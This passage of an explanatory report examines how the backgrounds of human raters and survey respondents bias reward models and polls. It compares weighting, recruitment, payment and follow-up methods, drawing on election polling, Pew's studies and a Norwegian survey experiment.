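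Christian and colleagues isolated one of these causes by keeping the preference data the same and changing the base model. Reward models are usually built from language models, so the base model can affect both the scores and the answers that training starts from. The researchers gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-word reply. Models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement more than those built on Google's Gemma, which favoured words about relationships. Earlier work had found that, of two models trained by the same developer on the same preferences, one scored "Freedom" highest and the other "Love".

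To test whether more ratings would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during training but remained after 77,000 comparisons, and the two models came close together only after roughly 100,000. At that point, reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. Another pair of Llama and Gemma models differed even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method may have preserved more of the base model.

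One-word replies are a narrow test of a model's values. But the difference can't come from the raters, who were the same. A developer with a few thousand ratings from a carefully chosen pool should therefore expect the base model to remain influential.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with survey respondents. The models were closest to Southerners with less formal education, unlike the OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues studied. How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. For example, similarity to PRISM's participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the order of groups by similarity was mostly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 for the groups in Pew's surveys.

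Shared pretraining text or similar preference data could explain this agreement. Part of it may also come from the measurement. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores will look most like groups whose members disagree with each other, because similar scores look like evenly divided opinion.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that in content moderation, models from different organisations differed from the judgements of one group of annotators by about the same amount, even though that group was the largest in the pool. This is another hint of a common cause, and the study suggests that the bias arose before the models were tuned for the task.

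The evidence suggests that pretraining and example answers shape a model's opinions on world affairs more than the raters do. The amount of human feedback made little difference at Anthropic, similar shifts occurred with AI feedback, and a reward model's views on countries did not carry over to the chatbot. The effect of written guidelines is harder to judge because Anthropic's study had no otherwise identical model trained without them.

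### The same answers with different raters

The most direct test is to train copies of one model on different people's judgements and keep everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers from a shared set of 1,761 chatbot replies to prompts about gender, scoring them on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

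The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the new answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85 percent of the time.

| Raters compared | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Women instead of men | 3.5 points less toxicity |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | 4.9 points more emotional awareness |
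| White instead of Black raters | 4.6 points more emotional awareness |

All three differences were statistically significant and consistent with the ratings. Men found the original answers less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced more toxicity. Black and conservative raters saw more emotional awareness in the original answers, so training on their ratings probably changed the models less. But GPT-4o-mini measures emotional awareness by its own standard, so these results show that the models differ, not that one group's judgement is better.

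The effects were also specific to the quality being rated. Changing the gender of the raters who judged toxicity did not significantly affect the trained model's emotional awareness, and changing the politics or ethnicity of the raters who judged emotional awareness did not significantly affect its toxicity.

These comparisons are extreme because one group supplied all the ratings each time. If the effect of gender were proportional to the share of women, reducing that share from 70 to 50 percent would increase toxicity by only about 0.7 points. The amplification described earlier could make the effect larger on prompts where men and women prefer different answers.

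Technical choices affected the models at least as much as the makeup of the rater pool did. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points compared with the untrained models, while training on majority votes reduced it by 16. Replacing the five-point scale with a yes-or-no choice shrank the reduction by about 4 points, slightly more than replacing women's ratings with men's did.

Even this experiment did not hold everything constant. Each answer had only three raters on average, so the groups probably did not judge exactly the same answers. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and Ali and colleagues had only 5,475 ratings for each quality. The results may not carry over to large commercial models trained on far more data.

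Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained one Llama model on the preferences of all 1,394 raters in PRISM and another on those of a panel of 145, drawn by lottery to match US adults on seven traits. GPT-5.2 judged which model's answers better followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The panel's model beat the full pool's 62 percent of the time. A model trained on all the raters, with their preferences reweighted, won only 52 percent of the time.

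The panel's model won 58 percent of the time against a model trained on PRISM's own US-representative group of 230 raters, even though only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from PRISM's US sample. Matching the demographics of US adults may have helped, but something else about the data or training could explain the result.

One possible explanation is that changing the raters also changed the prompts and answers, since PRISM's participants chose what to talk about. The models also differed in how often they saw their data. The panel supplied 5,737 comparisons and the full pool 57,750, but both models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its data about twenty times and the other model only twice. Sana and colleagues repeated the training with fewer steps for the panel and got the same ranking, which makes extra training a less likely explanation. Training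 a model on 145 raters picked without regard to demographics would be a stronger check.

Such experiments are rare partly because few public datasets record who gave each rating. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating raters. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes an experiment that adds known biases to preference data, including a preference for answers signed with certain groups' names. The base model signs with each group's names equally often, so any bias in the trained model must come from the preference data. This design can measure how much of a known bias carries over to the trained model, but it can't measure how biased real raters are.

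## How much bias can weighting remove?

A developer with a lopsided rater pool can keep the pool and count some raters more than others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 raters are men and 200 are women, while the target population is half men and half women. In the pool, 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women prefer answer A. The raw result is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 percent

A rater's weight is the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. Each man counts as 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 people and each woman as 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 people, so the weighted result is

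0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 percent

The weighted result is less precise, because half of it now depends on only 200 women. A standard approximation gives the effective sample size as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

The margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.9 points. Unlike the one in Meng's identity, this effective sample size reflects only lost precision, not any remaining bias.

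In a small pool, weighting can increase the expected squared error even if it removes all the bias. With 1,000 raters in this mix, weighting reduces the error only if the raw bias is more than about 1.2 points, which corresponds to a gap of 4 points between men and women. With 100 raters, the raw bias has to be more than 3.8 points, which corresponds to a gap of 12.5 points.

The weighted result is also correct only if the women in the pool resemble the women outside it. If only 30 percent of all women prefer A, the true figure is 45 percent. Weighting has then removed 6 of the original 11 points of bias, and no one can detect the other 5 from the raters' answers. If 55 percent of all women prefer A, the true figure is 57.5 percent, and weighting increases the error from 1.5 points to 7.5. This happens because the pool had too few women and those women were less likely to prefer A than women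 overall, and the two biases nearly cancelled out before weighting.

### Four ways to weight

The example uses *post-stratification*. The analyst divides the population into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree, averages the answers in each cell and combines the averages according to the cells' sizes in the population:

estimate = (N₁ȳ₁ + N₂ȳ₂ + … ) / (N₁ + N₂ + … )

Here N is the number of people in a cell and ȳ is the average answer of the participants in it. The method needs participants in every cell. Two genders, four age groups, four levels of education and 50 states already make 1,600 cells, more than a pool of 1,000 participants could fill.

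*Raking*, the method behind LEAP's public sample, needs only the population total for each trait. Suppose a pool of 100 has 50 male graduates, 20 other men, 20 female graduates and 10 other women, and the target is 50 percent men and 40 percent graduates. Raking adjusts the weights to match one trait at a time, and each adjustment slightly disturbs the one before.

| Step | Men | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
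| Before weighting | 70% | 70% |
| Match gender | 50% | 69% |
| Match education | 48.4% | 40% |
| Match gender again | 50% | 40.1% |

A few more rounds bring both traits to their targets.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* weights each participant by one divided by their probability of taking part, so someone with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten people. These probabilities are unknown for an opt-in panel, so analysts estimate them. They combine the panel with a dataset that represents the population and train a model to predict which of the two each person came from based on their traits. A participant's weight is the estimated probability that they came from the population dataset divided by the estimated probability that they came from the panel. Someone with an 80 percent chance of coming from the panel gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and someone with a 20 percent chance gets a weight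 of 4. A few people with very large weights can make the result unstable.

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) can use thousands of cells, even if many are empty. The analyst first fits a model that predicts the answer from people's traits, pulling the estimated effect of a trait towards zero when there is little data on it. The model then predicts the average answer in every cell, and the analyst averages these predictions, weighting each cell by its population as in ordinary post-stratification. An estimate for older Hispanic women in Ohio can therefore draw on the answers of all the older people, Hispanic people, women and Ohioans in the pool. Analysts have to fit a new model for each question, whereas the other three methods can produce one set of weights for a whole survey.

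### The Xbox poll

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) applied MRP to an extremely skewed pool. During the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, Xbox users could say each day whom they would vote for, and 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. The pool was 93 percent male and 65 percent under 30, while the electorate was 47 percent male and 19 percent under 30. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

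The team divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which made 176,256 cells, about one for every two respondents. It took the size of each cell from the 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 points of the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who must have been rare among games console users, the estimate of Obama's support was only one point above the 2012 exit poll (49.5 percent compared with 48.5).

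The adjustment used variables that predict vote choice unusually well, including party and past vote. A Democrat who voted for Obama in 2008 would probably do so again whether or not they owned an Xbox, so the Xbox respondents could stand in for similar voters outside the sample. Wang and colleagues also published the analysis after the election. They used the 2008 exit polls so that the method could in principle have been run during the campaign, but a forecast made in advance would have been a stricter test.

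Party affiliation also helps to separate changes of opinion from changes in who responds. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party affiliation and found that little of the movement in the polls came from people changing their minds. Gelman describes a feedback loop in which supporters of a candidate who is doing well become more willing to answer surveys, so a small rise in support looks like a big one. AI surveys could have the same problem. If a survey opened just after an impressive model came out, enthusiasts might be more likely to respond, and weighting by age or country would not correct for that.

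### Pew's test on opt-in panels

An election poll has one main question, and past vote is an excellent predictor of the answer. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, tests weighting on a wider range of questions. It compares answers from more than 30,000 interviews, drawn from three opt-in panels, with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, such as the share of adults who smoke and the share who own their home.

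Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. The biggest errors were for voting in the 2014 midterm elections (32 points) and volunteering in the past year (29 points). People who join survey panels are apparently much more likely than others to take part in civic life.

Weighting by age, sex, race, education and region reduced the average error to 7.6 points. The vendors had already filled demographic quotas, so there may have been little left for these weights to correct. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced the error to 6 points at best, removing about 30 percent of the original bias.

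The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method. Mercer and colleagues tested raking, propensity weighting, matching and combinations of the three. Matching pairs each person in a representative dataset with the most similar panellist and discards the unmatched panellists. On average, none of the more complicated methods beat raking by more than 0.3 points, while adding the political variables reduced bias by 1.4 points. They did not test MRP.

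The extra variables helped most with questions they were closely related to. They cut the error roughly in half for political engagement, as expected, since only registered voters can vote in most states. They made the estimates for personal finances slightly worse. They also lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, from 51 to 46 percent. There is no official figure for support, so nobody can check whether this change made the estimate more accurate.

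After raking on all the variables, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews left the average error at 6.3 points but reduced the calculated margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5. This is another example of the Big Data Paradox, this time in a weighted sample.

### US election polls since 2016

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, a professional body for pollsters, has reviewed the polls after each of the last three presidential elections. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) explains that college graduates were more likely than other people to answer polls and, in key states, more likely to support Hillary Clinton. Many state pollsters did not weight by education, so they overstated her support. One of them, Andrew Smith of the University of New Hampshire, later added education to the weights and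 told PolitiFact that "everything snapped back to being accurate."

Weighting could not have fixed all the polling errors of 2016. About 13 percent of Wisconsin voters decided in the final week, and they favoured Donald Trump by nearly 30 points. If they would otherwise have split evenly, that alone would have moved the margin between the candidates by almost 4 points. Many of the polls had already finished by then and would have missed this shift even with perfectly representative samples.

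By 2020, most pollsters had begun adjusting for education. Of the 317 late state polls that disclosed their adjustments, 92 percent did so. National polls still missed the margin by an average of 4.5 points, their largest error in 40 years, and most overstated Joe Biden's lead. In *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022) reweighted a set of polls to match the actual results and checked which groups' shares changed. The shares by age, race, gender and education hardly changed, but in one Pennsylvania poll the share of Republicans rose from 37 to 39 percent and the share of Democrats fell from 40 to 38.

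That could mean that too few Republicans answered, or that the Republicans who answered were unusually favourable to Biden, even though the polls may have had the right number of them. Suppose 38 percent of voters are Republicans and 94 percent of them support Trump, but only 90 percent of those who answer polls do, with the rest supporting Biden. Among Republicans, the polls then put Trump 4 points too low and Biden 4 points too high, so the overall margin is wrong by 0.38 × 8, or about 3 points, even if the pollster weights the parties perfectly. Clinton and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, because they had no answers from the people who ignored the polls. In their data, polls weighted by party and 2016 vote were no more accurate than the others.

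Past vote was more useful in 2024. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) compared different weights on the raw data from dozens of polls. The unweighted polls overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 8.6 points. Demographic weights reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4, although not every poll had recorded past vote.

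| Test | No weights | Demographic weights | Political variables added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, all 24 benchmarks | 8.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Pew, political engagement only | 22.3 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| 2024 election polls, error on the margin | 8.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

Weighting by past vote has its own risks. Some people misremember or misreport how they voted, and the weights can make a new poll resemble the previous electorate too closely. In 2024, people who had not voted in 2020 leaned Republican, and the polls included too few of them. Polls overall underestimated the Republican share for the third presidential election in a row, though by less than in 2020.

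Polls in battleground states also agreed more closely in 2024 than in 2020, with the typical spread within a state falling from 3.3 points to 2.3. Pasek and colleagues found no sign that pollsters had copied one another and attributed the agreement mainly to similar methods, including weighting by political variables. Polls that use the same weighting method can share the biases it fails to remove, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

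### Applying this to AI raters

Eckman and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI developers should borrow these methods because labelling closely resembles a web survey. In both, people read prompts and choose from fixed answers. But a survey estimates a population's answer to each question, while a developer uses the labels to teach a model how to judge new examples. Individual labels therefore don't have to match public opinion, as long as the labels as a whole reflect the views of the target population.

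They see three ways to prevent distorted data when people who take part label differently from people who don't. Developers can recruit a wider range of people, but many people have no interest in labelling data. Developers can also train raters to judge more uniformly, but this is expensive and removes disagreement that may be worth keeping. Or they can leave the judgements unchanged and give some more weight than others. Weighting works only if developers record the traits that affect both participation and labels, but some crowdworkers give false demographic details to protect their privacy.

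The evidence on raters' backgrounds suggests that demographic weights would often change results little. With two groups, weighting moves the result by the correction to one group's share times the gap between the groups. The largest gap between age groups in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues was 6 points, so raising an age group's share by 30 points would move the result by 1.8 points. But in the "lynching tree" conversation in DICES, Black and White raters differed by 34 points, so a 10-point correction would move the result by 3.4 points.

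Small pools are a bigger obstacle. Suppose one of 40 contractors is over 65 and the target share for that age group is 20 percent. That contractor gets a weight of 8, the effective sample size falls from 40 to about 18, and one person's preferences represent those of everyone over 65. If nobody in the pool is over 65, weighting can't represent that age group.

Pollsters can also weight by past vote, but AI developers have no equally strong predictor of which answers people will prefer. Pasek and colleagues point out that even pollsters cannot adjust other opinion polls as finely as election polls. How often people use chatbots and what they use them for might be better weighting variables than age or gender. A developer could get population figures for these variables by adding a few questions to a survey with a random sample.

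*Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (Dzialets, Potriasaeva et al., 2025) reports a survey of 18,032 people learning computer science in 173 countries. No census of this population exists, so JetBrains, the software company that ran the survey, made its own weighting targets. It took each country's target share from its earlier research on software professionals, assuming that learners live in much the same places. It then used people who had come through advertisements or friends as the benchmark for people from its own mailing list, who were more likely to use its products. The weights can be only as good as these assumptions, and Dzialets and colleagues acknowledge that loyal customers may still have been keener to finish the survey.

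### PAIR

Survey weights multiply answers, but many standard tools for training models expect a plain list of examples. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves this by copying examples. In Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), the developer first calculates each group's weight by dividing its share of the population by its share of the annotators, as in post-stratification. The developer then multiplies all the weights by a constant, so that none rounds to an unsuitable number, and includes each annotation in the training data as many times as its rounded weight.

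In the gender example, multiplying the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so the developer would include each man's ratings once and each woman's four times.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. For each tweet, they calculated the share p of 12 real annotators who had called it offensive. They then simulated a population split equally between two types of people. Type A called a tweet offensive with probability p − β, and type B with probability p + β, where β ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. They set any probability below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

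The table shows the four training sets and the expected share of "offensive" labels in each for a tweet with p = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

| Training set | Type A labels | Type B labels | Expected share "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 | 40% |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa five times on each set and measured calibration as the average gap between the predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share p. The models trained on the unbalanced sets had larger gaps, which grew with β. The models trained with PAIR did about as well as those trained on the representative set.

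The models' yes-or-no decisions were about equally accurate whichever set they had learned from. A decision changes only if the probability crosses a threshold, usually 50 percent, and most tweets' probabilities are not close enough to cross it. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore have missed the imbalance in the pool. The difference in probabilities would matter for a system that uses them directly, for example to choose which posts a human moderator sees first.

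PAIR did not clearly help with hate speech. Eckman and colleagues think this is because hate speech labels were rare, at 17 percent, and because of how they built the simulation. The limit at zero may explain much of this result. If p is 0.05 and β is 0.2, type A never reports hate speech and type B reports it 25 percent of the time. The simulated population's true rate is 12.5 percent, while the larger unbalanced set gives about 6 percent. The paper's formula compares predictions with the original 5 percent, so the unbalanced set would look better even though it represents the simulated population worse. For tweets with p between 0.4 and 0.6, where the limits never apply, PAIR improved calibration for hate speech too.

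The simulation shows that copying examples can transfer a correct set of weights to a model. It doesn't show how often developers will have correct weights, because selection was ignorable by design: each annotator's type was known, and the missing type B annotators were just like the ones who remained. Copying also adds no information. The 12 labels in the PAIR set have an effective sample size of 12² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8 independent labels.

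Results were less encouraging on real preference data, where the model that Sana and colleagues trained on reweighted PRISM data barely beat the one trained on unweighted data.

### Should forecasts match the public?

Weighting makes sense for a forecasting survey if the aim is to describe what a group believes. ESPAI's organisers could weight respondents to resemble everyone on their list of authors, which would give a better estimate of what AI researchers expect but not necessarily a better forecast.

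Weighting a pool of forecasters to match the public does not in itself make its forecasts more accurate. AI experts are a tiny fraction of US adults, so weighting a mixed pool to match the adult population would almost eliminate their influence. The pool's forecast for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks would be close to 2037, the forecast of LEAP's reweighted public sample, whatever the experts thought. This would improve accuracy only if the public turned out to be closer to the truth than the experts.

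The weights that give the most accurate estimate depend on the groups' errors. In the earlier example, men's guesses average 80 and women's average 90. If the true value is 88, the best mix gives women 80 percent of the weight, regardless of their share of the population. A forecaster can't know the best mix in advance, but the groups' past accuracy is a more relevant guide than their population shares.

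Election researchers draw a similar distinction between asking people whom they will vote for and asking who they think will win. Rothschild and Wolfers (2016), in *Forecasting Elections*, found that the second question consistently produced more accurate forecasts. Each answer to the first question adds only one person's vote, so the mix of respondents affects the result. People answering the second question can use what they know about friends, neighbours and published polls. A Romney supporter on Xbox could still have expected Obama to win. AI forecasting questions are mostly of the second kind, so an unrepresentative pool can still have the information needed to answer them.

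Questions about public opinion are an exception. A small representative poll of current public views would have been a natural starting point for AI Digest's question about how many Americans would call technology the country's biggest problem.

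## Does recruiting different people work better?

Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing altogether, so the developer has to recruit some of its members. But new recruits reduce bias only if they resemble the people who are missing, and some common recruiting methods bring in people even less typical than the existing participants.

| Method | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
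| Quotas | Wrong shares of groups that organisers can identify | Unusual people within each group |
| Targeted recruitment | Groups with few or no participants | Unusual people within each group |
| Probability sample | Gaps in the sampling frame, and people choosing themselves | Nonresponse |
| Higher pay | People who see the invitation but don't think it is worth their time | People who never see the invitation |
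| Reminders | People who missed or forgot the invitation | People who refuse |
| Intensive follow-up of a random subset | Most nonresponse bias, if most of the subset answers | People who still refuse |

Organisers using quotas set a number of places for each group and stop accepting people from a group once its places are full. Quotas depend on the same assumption as weighting, that the women in the pool resemble the women outside it, but they avoid large weights. A pool of 500 men and 500 women has an effective sample size of 1,000, compared with 640 for the weighted pool of 800 men and 200 women in the earlier example.

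### A Norwegian survey with random payments

Organisers can usually see whether higher pay brings in more answers, but not whether it makes the results more accurate. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) could check both in *Selection in Surveys* because Norway's statistics agency linked their survey to official records on everyone invited.

The survey was about how the March 2020 lockdown had affected people's work. The agency drew 10,000 adults at random from the whole population and invited 92 percent of them to answer online. It randomly assigned each of these people a 0, 1, 5, 7 or 10 percent chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they finished. The next table compares people who were offered nothing with those who had a 7 or 10 percent chance.

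| | Whole population | Participants offered nothing | Participants offered a 7 or 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | – | 45.7% | 51.6% |
| Average monthly earnings before the lockdown | $3,096 | about $3,670 | about $4,030 |
| Employed before the lockdown | 57% | 63% | 68% |

The payment raised the response rate by 6 percentage points, but it also increased the overestimate of earnings from 18 to 30 percent. The earnings and employment figures come from official records, so false answers can't explain the difference.

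This bias would have misled the government. Among participants with the higher chance of a prize, 58 percent had a job after the lockdown. An official who compared this with the known rate of 57 percent before the lockdown would have concluded that almost nobody had lost work, when employment had fallen by 7 points.

Weighting did not remove the bias. Weights based on people's municipalities, such as the local unemployment rate, hardly changed the results. Weights based on people's own age, gender, schooling and immigration status often made the results worse. In the higher-paid group, they increased the overestimate of job losses from 2.1 to 4.6 points. Dutz and colleagues also tried machine learning and other adjustment methods, but substantial bias always remained. Selection was therefore nonignorable, even though the agency knew far more about these people than most survey organisers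 would.

### Who joined because of the payment?

The agency assigned the payments at random, so if taking part is unrelated to the answer, the groups should give the same answers on average. But 7.5 percent of participants offered nothing had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4 percent of those with the higher chance of a prize. Organisers can run this test without official records.

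The same figures describe the people who took part only because of the prize. Applicants who responded were 0.457 × 7.5 = 3.4 percent of everyone invited without a payment, and 0.516 × 10.4 = 5.4 percent of everyone invited with one. The payment therefore brought in an extra 5.9 percent of the people invited, including about 1.9 percent who had applied for benefits:

1.9 / 5.9 = about 32 percent

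These extra participants had also earned more before the lockdown, an estimated $6,806 a month compared with $3,666 for people who took part without payment. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, gender, schooling or immigration status, so weighting on those traits could not correct for their absence.

The estimates for the extra participants are rough because there were only about 80. Their estimated employment rate before the lockdown was 102 percent, which is impossible, and chance could plausibly explain the difference in earnings. The evidence that participants differed from the population is much stronger than the evidence that paying them increased the gap.

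### How can higher pay increase bias?

Dutz and colleagues think there were two kinds of nonparticipants. Active nonparticipants saw the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time. Many of them may have been busy people with good jobs, and money can persuade them to take part. Passive nonparticipants may have been less likely to have a job, and money can't persuade them because they never saw the invitation.

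Suppose 50 of every 100 people invited would answer without pay or a reminder, and they earn an average of $3,500 a month. Another 10 are busy, earn $5,000 and answer only if paid. The other 40 earn $2,500 and don't open the invitation. A reminder would reach 10 of those 40, who would then answer with or without pay. The true average for all 100 is $3,250.

| What the organisers do | Response rate | Average among participants | Bias |
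|---|---|---|---|
| Send one invitation | 50% | $3,500 | $250 |
| Offer payment | 60% | $3,750 | $500 |
| Send a reminder | 60% | $3,333 | $83 |
| Do both | 70% | $3,571 | $321 |

Payment and a reminder each increase the response rate by 10 points in this example, but payment doubles the bias, while the reminder removes two-thirds of it. The Norwegian data had a similar pattern. Among people offered nothing, those who answered after the last major reminder had lower earnings and employment than those who answered earlier.

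Standard methods of correcting for unmeasured traits also worked poorly because of the two kinds of nonparticipants. One method assumes that if people who need a payment to participate earn more than those who don't, people who need a bigger payment earn more still. Extending this trend to the whole population gave average earnings between $5,813 and $8,463, about two to three times the true figure. Methods with weaker assumptions gave ranges that contained the truth but were too wide to be of much use, such as an employment rate between 34 and 83 percent.

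Dutz and colleagues propose a model with two conditions for taking part: a person has to see the invitation and find the offer good enough. Answers that arrive after a reminder provide information about the first condition, and random payments provide information about the second. In the model, about 38 percent of the people invited answered early whether or not they were paid, 5 percent answered early only if paid, 7 percent needed the reminder, and 1 percent needed both. The remaining 48 percent never answered, so the model has to extrapolate to them from the others, separately for each condition. Dutz and colleagues report that its estimates were narrower and closer to the truth than those from the other methods.

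The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago points out that organisers can randomise how much each person is paid without spending more in total than they would have anyway.

Researchers could use the same test on forecasts about AI. If AI Impacts assigned its pilot offers of $50 or nothing at random, it could compare the two groups' forecasts, although each group had only about 1,000 people. Similar forecasts would ease concern about bias from researchers who saw the email and declined, but not from those whose email went to spam. The full model suits forecasts less well because it assumes that a person's answer stays the same throughout the survey, which Dutz and colleagues warn is a less attractive assumption for beliefs about current or future events.

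### Pew's experiments with extra effort

Pew ran three experiments that seem to show nonresponse matters much less. Each time, it asked the same questions in a standard telephone survey lasting about five days and in a more rigorous one lasting weeks or months. In the rigorous surveys, interviewers called many more times and tried to persuade people who had refused. In 1997, according to Pew Research Center's *Possible Consequences of Non-Response for Pre-Election Surveys*, Pew also mailed letters with a $2 bill to households whose addresses it could find.

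| Year | Response rate, standard | Response rate, rigorous | Difference between the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 36% | 61% | 2.7 points on average |
| 2003 | 27% | 51% | Median under 2 points |
| 2012 | 9% | 22% | 2 points or less on 28 of 40 questions |

The 36 percent is Pew Research Center's figure for a typical survey that year, and the 61 percent comes from its *Survey Comparisons and Benchmarks* (2012).

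The few larger differences were on particular subjects, such as race. Pew Research Center's *Conservative Opinions Not Underestimated, But Racial Hostility Missed* describes the 1997 experiment, in which 64 percent of White respondents in the rigorous survey said that Black people who can't get ahead are responsible for their own condition, compared with 56 percent in the standard one. This gap did not reappear in 2003. Pew's *Polls Face Growing Resistance, But Still Representative* found no consistent difference in attitudes between typical respondents and the people who were hardest to interview. But those hardest to interview were less politically engaged. Of these, 46 percent said they had voted in 2002, compared with 56 percent in the standard survey, and fewer were Republicans (23 percent compared with 32).

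These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because two surveys can agree and both be wrong. In Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Representativeness of Public Opinion Surveys*, 55 percent of people in the 2012 standard survey had done volunteer work in the past year, while the government's figure was 27 percent. None of the 40 results differed by more than 4 points between the standard and rigorous surveys. If volunteering was one of them, the rigorous survey still had an error of at least 24 points, despite more than doubling the response rate.

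The Norwegian payment groups also differed by only about 3 points on unemployment benefits, a gap that would not have stood out in Pew's experiments. Only the official records showed how far every group was from the population.

Pew also had some direct evidence about nonrespondents, because it looked up landline households in commercial databases. Of the households that responded, 17 percent were registered Republican and 23 percent Democratic, compared with 17 and 22 percent of those that did not. The two groups also had similar wealth. But 54 percent of the responding households had voted in 2010, compared with 44 percent of the others. Nonresponse thus had little effect on the sample's party balance but a large effect on its civic engagement. The Norwegian survey asked about work, which affects how much time people have for surveys, so nonresponse probably affected its results more as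 it did civic engagement than as it did party balance.

Extra effort to raise response rates can even introduce a political bias. *An Experiment on Improving Response Rates* (Merkle and Edelman, 2009) describes a 1997 test of a colourful folder that interviewers held when they approached voters leaving polling stations in New Jersey and New York City. It carried the logos of news organisations and the words "Short" and "Confidential". The response rate was 55 percent with the folder and 50 percent without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. But the polls with the folder overstated the Democratic margin by 7.6 points, while the others understated it by 2.0, a statistically significant difference. An experiment in 2000 found that the logos, an obvious explanation, had no effect, so nobody knows why the folder appealed more to Democrats.

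### Following up a random subset

Organisers can also choose a random sample of nonrespondents and concentrate their money and staff on reaching them. In the earlier example, a survey reports 60 percent "yes" when the true figure is 51.5, because only 150 of the 1,000 people invited answer. The organisers pick 100 of the other 850 at random and visit them at home. All 100 answer, and 50 say yes. Each of these answers represents 8.5 nonrespondents, so counting it 8.5 times brings the estimate down to 51.5 percent.

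This removes the nonresponse bias with 100 visits instead of 850, but the estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

Some people will refuse again. If only 40 of the 100 answer, they represent 40 percent of the nonrespondents, so the unrepresented share of invited people falls from 85 to 51 percent. The ordinary response rate would rise only from 15 to 19 percent, which understates the follow-up's effect. But the result now depends on which 40 answered. If the organisers relied on payment, they might get the busy people in the earlier example and still miss those who never open their post.

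The research network J-PAL used to advise that raising the response rate in a subsample and giving its members more weight would reduce bias. Dutz and colleagues questioned this, and J-PAL changed its guidance in response to their findings. The method is still sound if nearly everyone in the subsample answers, or if the organisers use several kinds of contact to reach different kinds of people.

A cheaper method uses people who answered late without any special effort to reach them. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) extrapolates from the difference between early and late respondents to estimate the answers of people who never responded. In Norway this would have moved the earnings estimate in the right direction, because late respondents earned less than early ones and nonparticipants earned less than participants. The method would fail if late respondents were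 mostly busy people and those who never responded had no interest in the subject.

### What does an extra respondent cost?

For a 2023 survey, Pew paid its panel members between $5 and $20, with more for people from hard-to-reach groups (Pew Research Center, 2023). The reasoning is that payments often have the greatest effect on people who are otherwise unlikely to take part, as *The Effect of Targeted Incentives on Response Rates and Representativeness* explains. If so, paying these people more reduces bias more than paying everyone the same.

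NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, tested enclosing $2 or $5 with the last invitation to a survey about religion. The response rate was 14.8 percent with $5 and 12.5 percent with $2, and the larger payment also reached more people from groups that rarely respond. For every 1,000 people contacted, the $5 payment costs $3,000 more and brings in 23 more respondents, or about $130 per extra respondent. In Norway, the prizes in the higher-paid groups cost about $80 per extra participant, and those participants apparently made the estimates worse.

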